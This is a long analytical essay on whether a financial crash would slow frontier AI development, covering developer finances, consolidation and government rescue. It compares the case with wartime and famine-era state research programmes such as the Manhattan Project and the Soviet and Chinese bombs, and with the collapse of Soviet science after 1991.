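These commitments can spread financial trouble in several ways. If a developer stops paying rent, the cloud company that owns the chips may be unable to repay its lenders. The BIS also points to companies that must refinance when lenders are reluctant, and to hyperscalers that must honour guarantees they never expected to pay. Investors who lose money on AI shares may sell other assets to repay their own debts. The Bank of England saw some selling of this kind by hedge funds in November, but it had little effect on other markets.

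Other economists are less worried. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, judged that the risks to the financial system "appear moderate". The stress test that Chicago Booth published found that losses on AI debt could reach $140 billion, but mostly outside regulated banks. That would make a repeat of 2008 less likely, because ordinary banks would have less trouble lending to borrowers outside AI. The ECB accepts that euro-area banks have little direct exposure but notes their close links to funds that are directly exposed.

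Slok (2026) argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are steadier backers than banks. A bank's depositors can withdraw their money overnight, whereas a pension fund can wait 20 years for a data centre to pay off. This is a good reason to expect fewer forced sales, but a weaker reason to expect building to continue, because a patient investor can keep an old loan and still refuse to make a new one. The chips inside a data centre also wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. The ECB lists loans that outlast the assets they financed among the similarities with 2008.

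### Which developers could keep going

Developers inside profitable companies have the best chance of surviving a crash. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn* reports that Google's cash flow was roughly $64 billion in a single quarter. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together paid about $10 billion in interest over a full year. The ECB found negative free cash flow at most American hyperscalers, but if a crash made borrowing impossible, Alphabet could postpone new data centres and still pay for the ones it has.

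A hyperscaler that stops ordering new data centres will still owe rent on those it has already agreed to lease. The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion figure includes leases that have not started yet and contracts that buyers must pay for whether or not they use the service. A parent company might also sacrifice AI research to protect its main business, especially if a depression cut advertising. Oracle, whose debt is about 2.5 times its annual sales, has much less room for error than Alphabet.

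Developers that depend on outside money have to survive until investors return. Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the $81.3 billion from its share sale would cover the whole bill for about two years, even without revenue. If the bill kept quadrupling every year, as it has recently, the money would last less than a year. Anthropic would therefore have to slow its growth soon after a crash, but it would have time to do so in an orderly way.

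A very rich owner can keep funding a developer after other investors have stopped. Elon Musk backs SpaceXAI, and SpaceX also earns rent from Anthropic on the Colossus 1 data centre. But an owner's fortune may be mostly in shares, which would lose value in the same crash, and selling many of them quickly would push the price down further. Since SpaceX listed in June, its outside shareholders have also had a stake in whether it keeps spending on AI.

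A developer backed by a government depends on that government's priorities and credit. A government can usually borrow when companies can't, and it can accept losses that no private investor would. But it can also withdraw its support after an election or run short of money itself.

### OpenAI without new money

OpenAI's finances show how large the gap could be for a developer that lost access to investors. The company reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion. To break even on the same revenue, it would have to cut them by:

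10.9 ÷ (10 + 10.9) ≈ 52%

This treats the adjusted loss as cash spent, but the real cash gap could be larger or smaller. Companies often leave share-based pay out of an adjusted loss. An operating loss excludes most payments for new equipment but may include depreciation, which involves no payment in the quarter.

The result also depends on what happens to revenue. The table keeps costs at $20.9 billion before any cuts.

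| Revenue per quarter | Cut in costs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $8 billion | 62% |
| $10 billion | 52% |
| $12.5 billion | 40% |

The last row corresponds to the $50 billion annual rate that OpenAI reached in the autumn. Even at that rate, OpenAI would have to cut its spending by two fifths, and probably by more, because serving extra customers costs money.

Research would be the obvious target for cuts, since customers would not notice for some months, but cutting it might not save enough. If serving users takes half of OpenAI's costs, as it took about half of its compute in 2025, closing everything else would save about $10.5 billion, slightly less than the loss. OpenAI would also have to raise prices or limit free use. It could not make all these savings immediately, because it would still owe payments under long contracts for computing capacity.

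If OpenAI used $10.9 billion of its existing cash each quarter, a reserve of $50 billion would last a little over a year. OpenAI could also negotiate lower rents for its data centres, and the owners might agree if they had no other tenant. Oracle, for example, would gain little from evicting OpenAI if many other data centres were already empty.

### Whether a crash would slow progress

Croucher argues that AI would not necessarily suffer if its investors did. His main precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to build networks, including far more fibre-optic cable than anyone yet needed. Many went bankrupt after 2000. WorldCom and Global Crossing both failed in 2002, but their networks kept running under other owners. Demand eventually caught up, and internet companies benefited from capacity that its builders had never paid for in full.

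AI could follow a similar path. If neoclouds failed, their creditors might rent out the chips cheaply to get some income from them. If rents fell by half, a developer could halve its compute budget and still rent as much as before. Cheap compute would be most valuable to a company with cash and no expensive old contracts. The telecom builders were more like CoreWeave or Oracle than Google DeepMind, so their bankruptcies do not show that the leading AI developers would fail.

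Fibre-optic cable can lie unused for years at little cost and remain useful for decades, but AI chips have much shorter lives and use a lot of electricity whenever they run. If demand took five years to recover, as it might after a depression, many of the chips would be near the end of their lives. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

It is also uncertain whether a crash would leave many chips idle. Chip rents rose in early 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more computing capacity than they could get. But the ECB warns that a debt-funded boom can end in overbuilding even if AI transforms the economy. A surplus would be most likely if demand fell while data centres already under construction continued to open.

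The opposing argument is that AI has improved so quickly because developers have had more compute every year. Cheap old chips would help for a while, but they could not replace the new ones that nobody had ordered. Forecasts cited by the ECB put total capital expenditure by the biggest American technology companies at about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Progress that depends on spending of this size would be at risk if lenders stopped funding their share of it.

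According to Epoch AI's figures, chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so they sold roughly 13 million in 2025 alone. If they had continued to sell 13 million a year, the total would have grown by 67% in 2026 and 40% in 2027. If a crash had halved sales, it would have grown by 33% in 2026. Either way, growth would have been far slower than in 2025. Estimating how many months of progress would be lost requires a separate calculation.

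Data centres take so long to build that if lenders withdrew in 2027, capacity would fall mainly in 2028 and afterwards. The 2026 market fall does not yet imply a cut in total spending. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He still expected big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, as Oreskovic reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

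Some construction may move abroad instead of stopping. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said after the midterms that every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States. Moving abroad can help a company facing hostile voters, but it would do little for one that could not borrow anywhere.

Both arguments have merit. Cheap chips and rich parent companies make it likely that somebody would continue to train better models after a crash, but not that compute would keep growing at its recent pace. A crash limited to AI shares and debt would therefore probably cause a slowdown, partly hidden at first by data centres already under construction. A halt would require something much worse, such as a depression that also destroyed the profits of Google and Meta and left governments unwilling or unable to step in.

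### How the survivors would gain

A company with cash can buy assets from one that has run out. If a neocloud defaulted, its lenders would probably prefer a quick sale to running thousands of chips themselves. The buyer would get working hardware, an electricity supply and perhaps planning permission, which matters more now that voters are resisting new sites. Alphabet could pay for such a purchase out of a few weeks' cash flow, while most other bidders would struggle to borrow.

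When a large developer fails, the concentration of the field depends heavily on who takes over its chips. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used about 26% of the compute held by the five largest American developers. If OpenAI gave up 52% of its own compute and Google took all of it, Google's share would rise to about 41%. If the other four developers divided it equally instead, the three largest would together hold about 73% of the total, compared with 74% before. The field can therefore stay about as concentrated as it was, provided that several rivals can afford to buy the chips.

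After a market crash, few potential buyers might be able to rescue a failing AI developer. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and CoreWeave. These investors have a strong reason to rescue the companies they partly own and may know their finances better than other bidders do, but the crash would hurt the investors too. Part of the recent profit at Alphabet and Amazon came from revaluing their Anthropic shares, and that gain could become a loss.

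Surviving developers could also hire researchers from failing ones. A researcher whose shares in a failing employer have lost most of their value gives up little by moving to Google, especially if Google still has chips for experiments. A company that loses its best people may then find it harder to raise money, which would give the rest a reason to leave.

Competition law could slow this process. American regulators can oppose a merger that would reduce competition, but a buyer can defend it by showing that the other company would otherwise fail and has no better offer. That defence is easier in a crash. A buyer may also achieve much the same result without a merger by hiring a developer's staff and renting its former data centres.

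### Government rescue

Governments might rescue a developer because they want its technology or because its failure would hurt lenders and suppliers. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, the US government lent money to General Motors and Chrysler and took shares in both. In 2025, when there was no general crash, it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It could plausibly make a similar deal with an AI developer, particularly if officials feared falling behind China.

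A rescue can preserve a company as an independent competitor or merge it into a larger one. General Motors remained independent after its rescue, but when the investment bank Bear Stearns was close to failure in March 2008, the Federal Reserve helped to finance its sale to JPMorgan, which was already a large bank. In AI, a government could keep OpenAI in business with a loan or help Microsoft to buy what was left of it. The loan would preserve a competitor, but the sale might be quicker and cost taxpayers less.

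Cost would seriously limit government support for AI developers. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt around the world reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion a year. The United States could afford that, but few other countries could support a developer of that size for long. Even in the United States, voters who had just rejected data centres might object to paying for them.

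Central banks could help indirectly by lowering interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for everyone. ECB economists concluded that the interest-rate environment could make an AI crash significantly harder to cushion, according to Central Banking's *Europe's stability at risk if AI bubble bursts*. In early December 2026, with inflation still a concern, investors saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, even though AI shares had fallen.

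### What could keep the field open

Cheap computing capacity would help small developers as well as large ones. A team that could not afford to train a strong model in 2026 might manage it if it could rent bankrupt cloud companies' chips for a fraction of the old price. How much small developers benefit depends on whether creditors rent the chips out by the hour, so that many teams can use them, or sell whole data centres, which only a few companies can bid for.

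A start-up could adapt an open-weight model to a particular job, such as checking contracts, and charge less than OpenAI without having to train a model from scratch. The Bank of England expects that open-weight models could be cheaper to run than proprietary ones, which would appeal to customers who were short of money. This competition would take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic just when they needed it. But if the companies that release open-weight models also cut back on training new ones, start-ups would have to compete using ageing models.

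Some researchers would found companies instead of joining Google or Meta. Layoffs would make it easier to recruit a team, and founders could expect cheaper offices and chips. But they would struggle to find investors who had not just lost money on AI. They might get around this by choosing work that needs less money, such as more efficient training methods or products built on existing models. Few of these companies could pay for frontier training until investors returned.

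## Research programmes that states kept going through war and famine

Some governments have kept expensive research going in conditions far worse than a market crash. The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons through years when many of their people starved.

States kept this research going by designating priority programmes, which they supplied ahead of civilian needs and often ahead of the rest of their armed forces. In a country at war, other factories may already be using all the available copper and machinists, so even a project with a huge budget can get them only if somebody decides who will go without.

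### How the Manhattan Project got its supplies

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bombs, left unusually detailed records of how a state keeps a research programme going through a war. The official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, has a whole volume on priorities.

President Roosevelt approved the plan in June 1942, and in December he ordered that the project should have first claim on materials, equipment and staff. Officials then had to turn this directive into instructions that factories could follow. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry, used a rating system that required factories to fill higher-rated orders first.

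The Manhattan Project's general priority rating began at only AA-3, the same as ordinary war construction, because a top rating would have drawn attention to secret work. Early in 1943 the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already had the higher rating of AA-1. The project's head, General Leslie Groves, had obtained the right to give the highest rating, AAA, to any item he could not otherwise get in time. No other programme had this power. Between October 1944 and February 1945, the project accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA orders, compared with 23% for the rest of the Army.

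If a priority rating was not enough, the War Production Board could order a factory to make a particular item before anything else. It issued about 1,200 such directives to steel mills and foundries for the Manhattan Project. In August 1944, another directive moved about 300 machinists to a plant that made equipment for separating uranium. Another required the regional power authority to supply the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, before any other customer in an emergency, regardless of its contracts.

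The project recruited workers in much the same way. Government employment offices sent suitable applicants to it before offering them any other job. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, officials forced other employers to release theirs, even if those employers were doing urgent war work and objected, according to the Manhattan District's volume on personnel.

According to the official history, the project's constant last-minute orders disrupted factories and delayed other important programmes. At Duriron, an Ohio valve maker, the project took about 95% of the capacity for machining alloy steel, competing with orders for aviation fuel, ammunition chemicals and tyre cord. Civilian firms had been short of materials even earlier. In February 1942 the War Production Board (1942) sent the Senate a report that included plans to protect businesses hurt by the shortages.

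Officials tried to limit the damage by looking for supplies that nobody else needed as badly. The copper needed for the magnets at one uranium plant would have held up the production of shells, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead. It also acquired about 4,000 second-hand machine tools. When the Navy began cancelling contracts at an aircraft factory on Long Island, the project stationed an officer inside to stop others from taking the tools first.

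### A large project in a much larger war

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 63% went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated uranium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%.

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that the project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Because of turnover, the total number of people who worked on it up to August 1945 was probably about half a million. A priority rating could bring workers to the desert site at Hanford, but a fifth of the construction workforce there left in an average month.

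Even so, the project took slightly less than 1% of US war spending, about a third of what the country spent on tanks. This helps to explain why the project could so often get supplies before other users. If it had needed half of the country's steel, giving it priority would have crippled the armed forces.

### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

The atomic project began inside a civilian agency that also ran much of the other American war research. Roosevelt created the agency's first committee in June 1940, at the urging of the engineer Vannevar Bush, and expanded it a year later into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes how the OSRD paid universities and companies to do research in their laboratories instead of building its own.

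Ideas came from the armed forces, allied governments and the agency's own scientists. For weapons research, a small group of specialists turned each idea into a proposal, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. Researchers could start under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The agency prioritised speed, so it mostly avoided basic research and applied what scientists already knew.

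When nobody knew which method would succeed, the OSRD often funded several at once. It backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, three of which were still being pursued when the Army took over the research in May 1943. It also backed efforts both to synthesise penicillin and to grow more of it from mould. Synthesis failed, but growing it from mould raised monthly output to nearly 650 billion units by June 1945, enough to treat roughly 650,000 patients.

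The agency chose contractors that seemed likely to deliver good results quickly, mostly institutions that already had the best people and equipment. Gross and Sampat (2020) report in *America, Jump-started* that ten institutions received 60% of its funding. Nearly half went to three universities, MIT, Harvard and Caltech. All three had representatives among the agency's leaders, so personal connections may also have helped. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that the agency was neglecting small businesses, independent inventors and less famous universities.

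### What the wartime contracts did to later research

The OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in current dollars. At the height of the war, the US government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

Gross and Sampat wanted to know whether this had lasting effects. They divided American patents into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They then compared clusters according to the share of their patents from 1941 to 1948 that the OSRD had funded:

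ln(patents) = cluster effect + year effect + β(year) × ln(OSRD share) + error

The first two terms remove national trends and permanent differences between clusters, much as in the Depression study. But β has a separate value for each year, which shows when clusters with more OSRD funding pulled ahead of those with less. They followed similar paths before the war. The better-funded clusters then jumped ahead, fell back briefly when the contracts ended, and grew faster for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

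Continued government spending does not seem to explain the effect, which was similar in clusters that received little federal research money after the war. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions don't explain it either. Gross and Sampat think the contracts brought together enough skilled people and companies to attract others.

The gains occurred only in counties that had been among the top 5% for patents in the 1930s, and some may have come at the expense of other places, since patenting declined in clusters with little OSRD funding. But within the successful clusters, patenting became less concentrated. New companies arrived, established ones entered new fields, and the dominant patent holder lost some of its share.

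After the Depression, by contrast, independent inventors never recovered in counties where banks had failed. A state can concentrate research in a few institutions during an emergency without keeping it there permanently. But newcomers entered these clusters during a long post-war boom, when they could find investors and customers. A country that was poor after a crisis might not see the same recovery.

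### The Soviet bomb and the famine of 1946–47

The United States was rich, and its economy grew during the Second World War. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry, so its atomic bomb project is a harder test of what a priority programme can do.

Soviet nuclear research largely stopped after the German invasion in 1941. It resumed in September 1942, but only on a small scale. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the uranium situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" despite progress in 1943 and 1944.

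Stalin responded to the bombing of Hiroshima two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, by signing a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria in charge of a Special Committee for the bomb. The committee decided how much money, labour and material its main agency needed, and the state planners had to provide them. No outside organisation could interfere with the agency or ask about its work without special permission.

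In *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System* (2020), the historian Evgeny Artemov explains that official documents called the Soviet atomic bomb "task no. 1". The project's requests for metal, fuel and electricity went into the national supply plan automatically. Builders could start work before anyone had approved the designs or the budget. Ministries protested in vain that they would miss their other targets, and managers who failed to deliver could face criminal charges. When the search for uranium fell behind, the minister of geology lost his job and some of his senior staff went on trial.

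The programme also used forced labour. Its main builder, the interior ministry's construction agency, could use prisoners, prisoners of war, returning Soviet citizens and military construction units. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to the share of Americans who worked on the Manhattan Project.

In 1946 a severe drought struck the Soviet countryside, which the war had already ruined. The state kept collecting grain and even exported some. Between 1 million and 1.5 million people probably died in the famine that followed. The atomic bomb programme expanded during the worst of the famine. The USSR Council of Ministers ordered the main laboratories of the new weapons centre to start work between September and December 1946, and the rest by June 1947. Kurchatov's team started the first Soviet reactor, in Moscow,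 on 25 December 1946.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Haste did harm, including serious accidents at the plutonium works. The bomb programme's financial cost is uncertain, partly because its operating budget followed its needs. Artemov concludes that the programme disrupted the rest of the economy but that there was no other way to supply it. The disruption is well documented, but it is harder to know whether a slightly less favoured programme would have failed or only taken a year or two longer.

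The Soviet bomb programme also had advantages unrelated to its priority. Spies supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Red Army controlled uranium mines in Eastern Europe. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Soviet physicists had also done outstanding nuclear physics before the war.

### China's bomb through famine and the Cultural Revolution

China's leaders decided in January 1955 to develop nuclear weapons, with Soviet help. The Soviet Union refused to supply a sample bomb in June 1959 and had withdrawn its advisers by August 1960. During the same period, China went through one of the worst famines in history. At least 15 million people, and perhaps more than 30 million, died between 1959 and 1961, largely because of the government's own farming and industrial policies.

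China's leaders seriously considered suspending the nuclear weapons programme. In the summer of 1961 some officials argued that the country could not afford it and should rebuild the economy first. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw weapons research, wanted to continue, and Mao Zedong supported him. In late 1962 the premier, Zhou Enlai, took charge of a special commission that could order ministries to supply what the bomb builders needed.

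Despite the programme's priority, workers at remote nuclear sites went hungry, and Nie asked military units to send food for the scientists. China also had to shelve its nuclear submarine project in the early 1960s and resumed it only in 1965.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that the programme had cost 10.7 billion yuan, or about $4.1 billion at 1957 prices. By their estimate, China spent more than the United States had on the Manhattan Project despite being far poorer, although it spread the spending over ten years.

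The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, threatened research more through political violence than through food shortages. Rival groups fought for control of workplaces and persecuted educated people, and universities stopped normal admissions. China nevertheless tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. Zhou put the ministries responsible for nuclear weapons and missiles under military control, but in 1968 a mob still beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on missile materials. Zhou then ordered protection for other important scientists.

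The hydrogen bomb came only a year after the turmoil began, so its designers had done much of the work before then. A programme can continue for a while with people it has already trained, so the effects of losing a generation of students take longer to appear.

### North Korea in the 1990s

North Korea's economy collapsed after the Soviet Union stopped supplying cheap fuel and other goods, and floods in 1995 made a food shortage much worse. Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely, but many are between 600,000 and 1 million.

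In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors, and it was not making plutonium during most of the famine. But it continued to develop missiles, one of which flew over Japan in August 1998, and obtained uranium-enrichment technology from Pakistan. It restarted Yongbyon after the agreement broke down in 2002 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

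North Korea's nuclear programme survived the famine, but because of the freeze, the state never had to run all of it at full speed while people starved. The programme was also relatively cheap. South Korean officials estimated in 2012 that it had cost between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion in total, though outsiders cannot reliably check this. Since the 1970s, North Korea had also run much of its arms industry separately from the civilian economy, with its own factories and supply system, so it did not have to invent a way to protect the programme during the crisis.

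### Programmes that stalled

Germany began nuclear research in 1939, with some of the best physicists in the world. Fear of a German bomb helped start the American project, but Germany "didn't get far", according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* In 1942 officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they gave the scientists only modest support. Germany spent well under 1% of what the United States did, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied attacks on a plant in Norway also deprived them of most of their heavy water, which their reactor design required.

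Germany could run a priority programme under attack. It spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, hundreds of times what it spent on nuclear research. After British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the government moved production into tunnels and used concentration camp prisoners as workers. Thousands of them died. The first V-2s struck Paris and London in September 1944. The nuclear programme stayed small largely because German leaders did not expect it to help them in time for the war.

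American leaders could have made a similar choice. Gross and Sampat recount that at least two members of Bush's committee doubted whether uranium research belonged in a wartime programme. In the spring of 1941, a panel of physicists then recommended more work, and encouraging results from Britain helped persuade Bush and Roosevelt.

The Japanese army and navy each had a small nuclear project, and both projects lacked uranium. Experts advised the navy that even the United States would probably not build a bomb during the war, which gave officers little reason to divert scarce metal and electricity to the work. In April 1945 an air raid on Tokyo destroyed the army project's separation equipment.

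By 1990 Iraq had a large secret nuclear weapons programme and had begun a rushed attempt to make a single bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 wrecked some of its facilities, and international inspectors found and dismantled most of the rest. Sanctions made it hard to import replacements. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it, although Saddam Hussein still wanted to keep the necessary expertise.

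| Programme | Leaders' belief in it | Territory | Access to inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Strong | Secure | Uranium from Eastern Europe, stolen designs | Test in 1949 |
| China, 1955–64 | Strong, after some debate | Secure | Own uranium, Soviet equipment until 1960 | Test in 1964 |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | Strong | Secure | Own uranium, foreign technology | Test in 2006 |
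| Germany, 1939–45 | Weak | Bombed, then invaded | Uranium, but too little heavy water | No working reactor |
| Japan, 1941–45 | Weak | Bombed | Very little uranium | No bomb material |
| Iraq after 1991 | Strong | Open to inspectors and air strikes | Restricted by sanctions | Dismantled |

The three states that succeeded were all desperately poor, so hunger and poverty do not distinguish the successes from the failures. These three could obtain the few materials they needed, and no enemy was bombing their laboratories. Iraq shows that a determined leader also needs secure territory. Germany and Japan are harder to interpret because they lacked several things at once. Their leaders may also have had little faith in a bomb because they could see how hard it would be to build one under attack.

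### How far the successes can mislead

Six cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Successes are easier to find than failures, because a bomb test is hard to miss, while a secret project that ran out of materials may leave only a few files in an archive. Studying only the nuclear powers would therefore overstate how often states overcome hardship, because it leaves out those that failed.

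Other priority projects in the same countries did much worse. In 1947, while the Soviet Union was recovering from famine, Stalin ordered prisoners to build a railway across the Arctic. His successors abandoned it in 1953. China made steel a national priority in 1958 and told villagers to smelt it in backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was useless, and the campaign took workers away from the harvest shortly before the famine. Both projects had strong political backing and plenty of labour, but they were badly conceived.

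The German invasion had almost stopped the Soviet bomb programme by 1942, so the programme counts partly as a failure. It recovered because the Soviet Union won the war and could then give it far more resources.

The cases therefore support only the conclusion that a state can keep one or two favoured programmes running through extreme hardship. They don't show that states usually do so, or that a wide range of research survives alongside those programmes.

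### Whether a state could do the same for AI

A government could support a frontier developer with many of the Manhattan Project's methods. It could tell a power company to supply certain data centres first, excuse engineers from military service, or order a cloud company to rent its chips to one customer. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave American presidents powers much like those of the War Production Board. Officials would find it easier to believe in AI than in the atomic bomb of 1941, because they could try the existing models themselves.

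Cost would be a greater obstacle. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, by Wellerstein's estimate, or a little over $40 billion at 2026 prices. Anthropic now spends nearly that much on compute in a year. In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output, while the five biggest AI spenders plan capital expenditure equal to about 2.5% of American output for 2026.

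A state in serious trouble could support one frontier developer much more easily than the whole industry. Anthropic's annual compute bill is a little over 0.1% of American output. Officials would have to choose which developers to support, and if they followed the example of America's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, they would choose the organisations that already had the best staff and equipment. North Korea could not support even one, since its economy is probably smaller than Anthropic's annual compute bill.

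Frontier AI differs most from a bomb programme in needing a steady supply of new chips. Oak Ridge was extremely expensive to build, but once its plants were running they mainly needed uranium, electricity and maintenance. The bombs could be stored for years. The Soviet Union's first bomb was valuable even though the United States had many more, because a few bombs could deter an attack. An AI developer whose chips are three years older than its rivals' will probably not stay at the frontier for long.

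Reallocation could make up for this at first. The Manhattan Project borrowed silver from the Treasury, and a government could similarly take over AI chips already in data centres. By Epoch AI's figures, half of the AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 would come to about 7 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times what OpenAI was using. The government could therefore greatly increase one developer's compute without new chips, but only once.

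After that, the state would need a chip industry, and a priority rating can't give local factories expertise they lack. The Soviet Union could mine uranium in territory it controlled and copy a bomb design its spies had stolen. A country cut off from TSMC and ASML would need years to replace them, even with unlimited money. China is better placed than most because Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories can make, though in smaller numbers and with less advanced equipment.

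However, a government might not need to stay at the frontier. If it wanted a model mainly for cyberattacks or military planning, an older one it could run securely might be good enough. A priority programme could then continue useful AI work for years on hardware already installed, while the best models came from elsewhere.

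## What happened to Soviet science when the state collapsed

The Soviet bomb programme survived a famine because the state could force ministries and factories to supply it. That state dissolved at the end of 1991, and its successors could not afford the research system it had built. About 97% of the money for Soviet science had come from the central budget, and roughly three quarters of research and development was defence-related (Dezhina and Graham, *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, 2002). When that budget disappeared, scientists had no other large funder.

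### Money fell faster than staff numbers

Most of the Soviet research system was in Russia, where R&D spending fell by 58% in 1992 alone. The spending figures below come from Science & Engineering Indicators' *International R&D expenditures and R&D as percentage of GDP, by selected country* (2004), and the staff figures from Dezhina and Graham.

| Year | Russian R&D spending (billions of 1995 dollars) | R&D staff (1990 = 100) |
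|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 28.4 | 100 |
| 1991 | 20.5 | 86.3 |
| 1992 | 8.6 | 78.9 |
| 1993 | 7.8 | 67.7 |
| 1994 | 7.4 | 56.9 |
| 1995 | 6.6 | 54.6 |
| 1996 | 7.4 | 51.0 |
| 1997 | 8.0 | 48.1 |
| 1998 | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| 1999 | 8.3 | 44.9 |
| 2000 | 9.4 | – |
| 2001 | 10.9 | – |

By 1995 Russia was spending 77% less on science than in 1990 but still had 55% of the staff, so spending per worker had fallen by more than half. The new government was trying to replace the whole political and economic system and regarded science as a luxury. It worried far more about striking miners and discontented soldiers than about protesting researchers.

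Institute directors lost their funding just as the end of price controls made utilities much more expensive. They nearly stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries, and often they could not pay those either. An early version of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) reports salaries of $7 and even 20 cents a month, when the average Russian wage was about $26. According to the National Academies, a common estimate for a mid-level researcher in the 1990s was $100 a month. Some laboratories had intermittent water and telephone service, and many directors raised money by renting out rooms.

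### Where the scientists went

Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 35.2% in higher education, by 31% in industrial science, and by 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the country's basic research. These are Russian government estimates that Ganguli cites. The Academy figure probably understates the loss, because institutes kept "ghost members" on their staff lists who earned their living elsewhere. By one anecdotal estimate, only about a tenth of Russian researchers were working full time in science.

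Most of those who left science stayed in Russia. For every scientist who emigrated in the early 1990s, about ten took other work at home, according to Dezhina and Graham. The science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent emigrants a year between 1991 and 1996. Estimates that include long contracts abroad range from 7,000 to 40,000 for 1993–96, so the real number is uncertain.

Well-known scientists were the first to emigrate. About 70% of the researchers who left around 1990 continued their careers abroad, compared with only 20–40% of those who left in 1992–93. The share of Russian researchers under 40 also fell, from 33% in 1994 to 26% in 1998, which left fewer people to take over when the older generation retired.

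### George Soros's emergency grants

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation began with emergency grants of $500 in cash, about a year's pay, to more than 28,000 scientists. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the eligibility threshold, and that more of these scientists stayed in research.

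The effect of a grant is usually hard to measure, because the people who win grants tend to be better researchers anyway. Soros wanted to pay scientists within months, so his foundation used a simple rule instead of a long review. It paid every applicant who had at least three publications since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals, had a low income and promised to spend most of 1993 on research.

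Suppose two physicists each published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper. The physicist whose earlier paper came out in 1988 qualified for the grant, while the one whose earlier paper came out in 1987 did not. Because the two are otherwise much alike, later differences between many such pairs probably come from the grant.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and imperfect records make it look as if some people below the cutoff were paid. Ganguli therefore used a method called a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which scales up the difference at the cutoff:

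effect of a grant = jump in publications ÷ jump in the share of scientists with a grant

Scientists just above the cutoff published about 0.4 more papers in 1994–97 than those just below it, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives about 2.7 extra papers per grant. The study's main estimate, which also adjusts for career length, is lower. The results below come from the 2011 version of the study.

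| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | No clear effect |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 percentage points |

As a check, Ganguli repeated the analysis for people who had just reached or just missed a fourth publication. All of them qualified for the grant, and there was no jump in later papers. The size of the effect is uncertain because Ganguli attributes the whole difference in output to a small difference in grant receipt. The results apply only to scientists near the cutoff, who published little, so they do not show what the money did for the country's best researchers.

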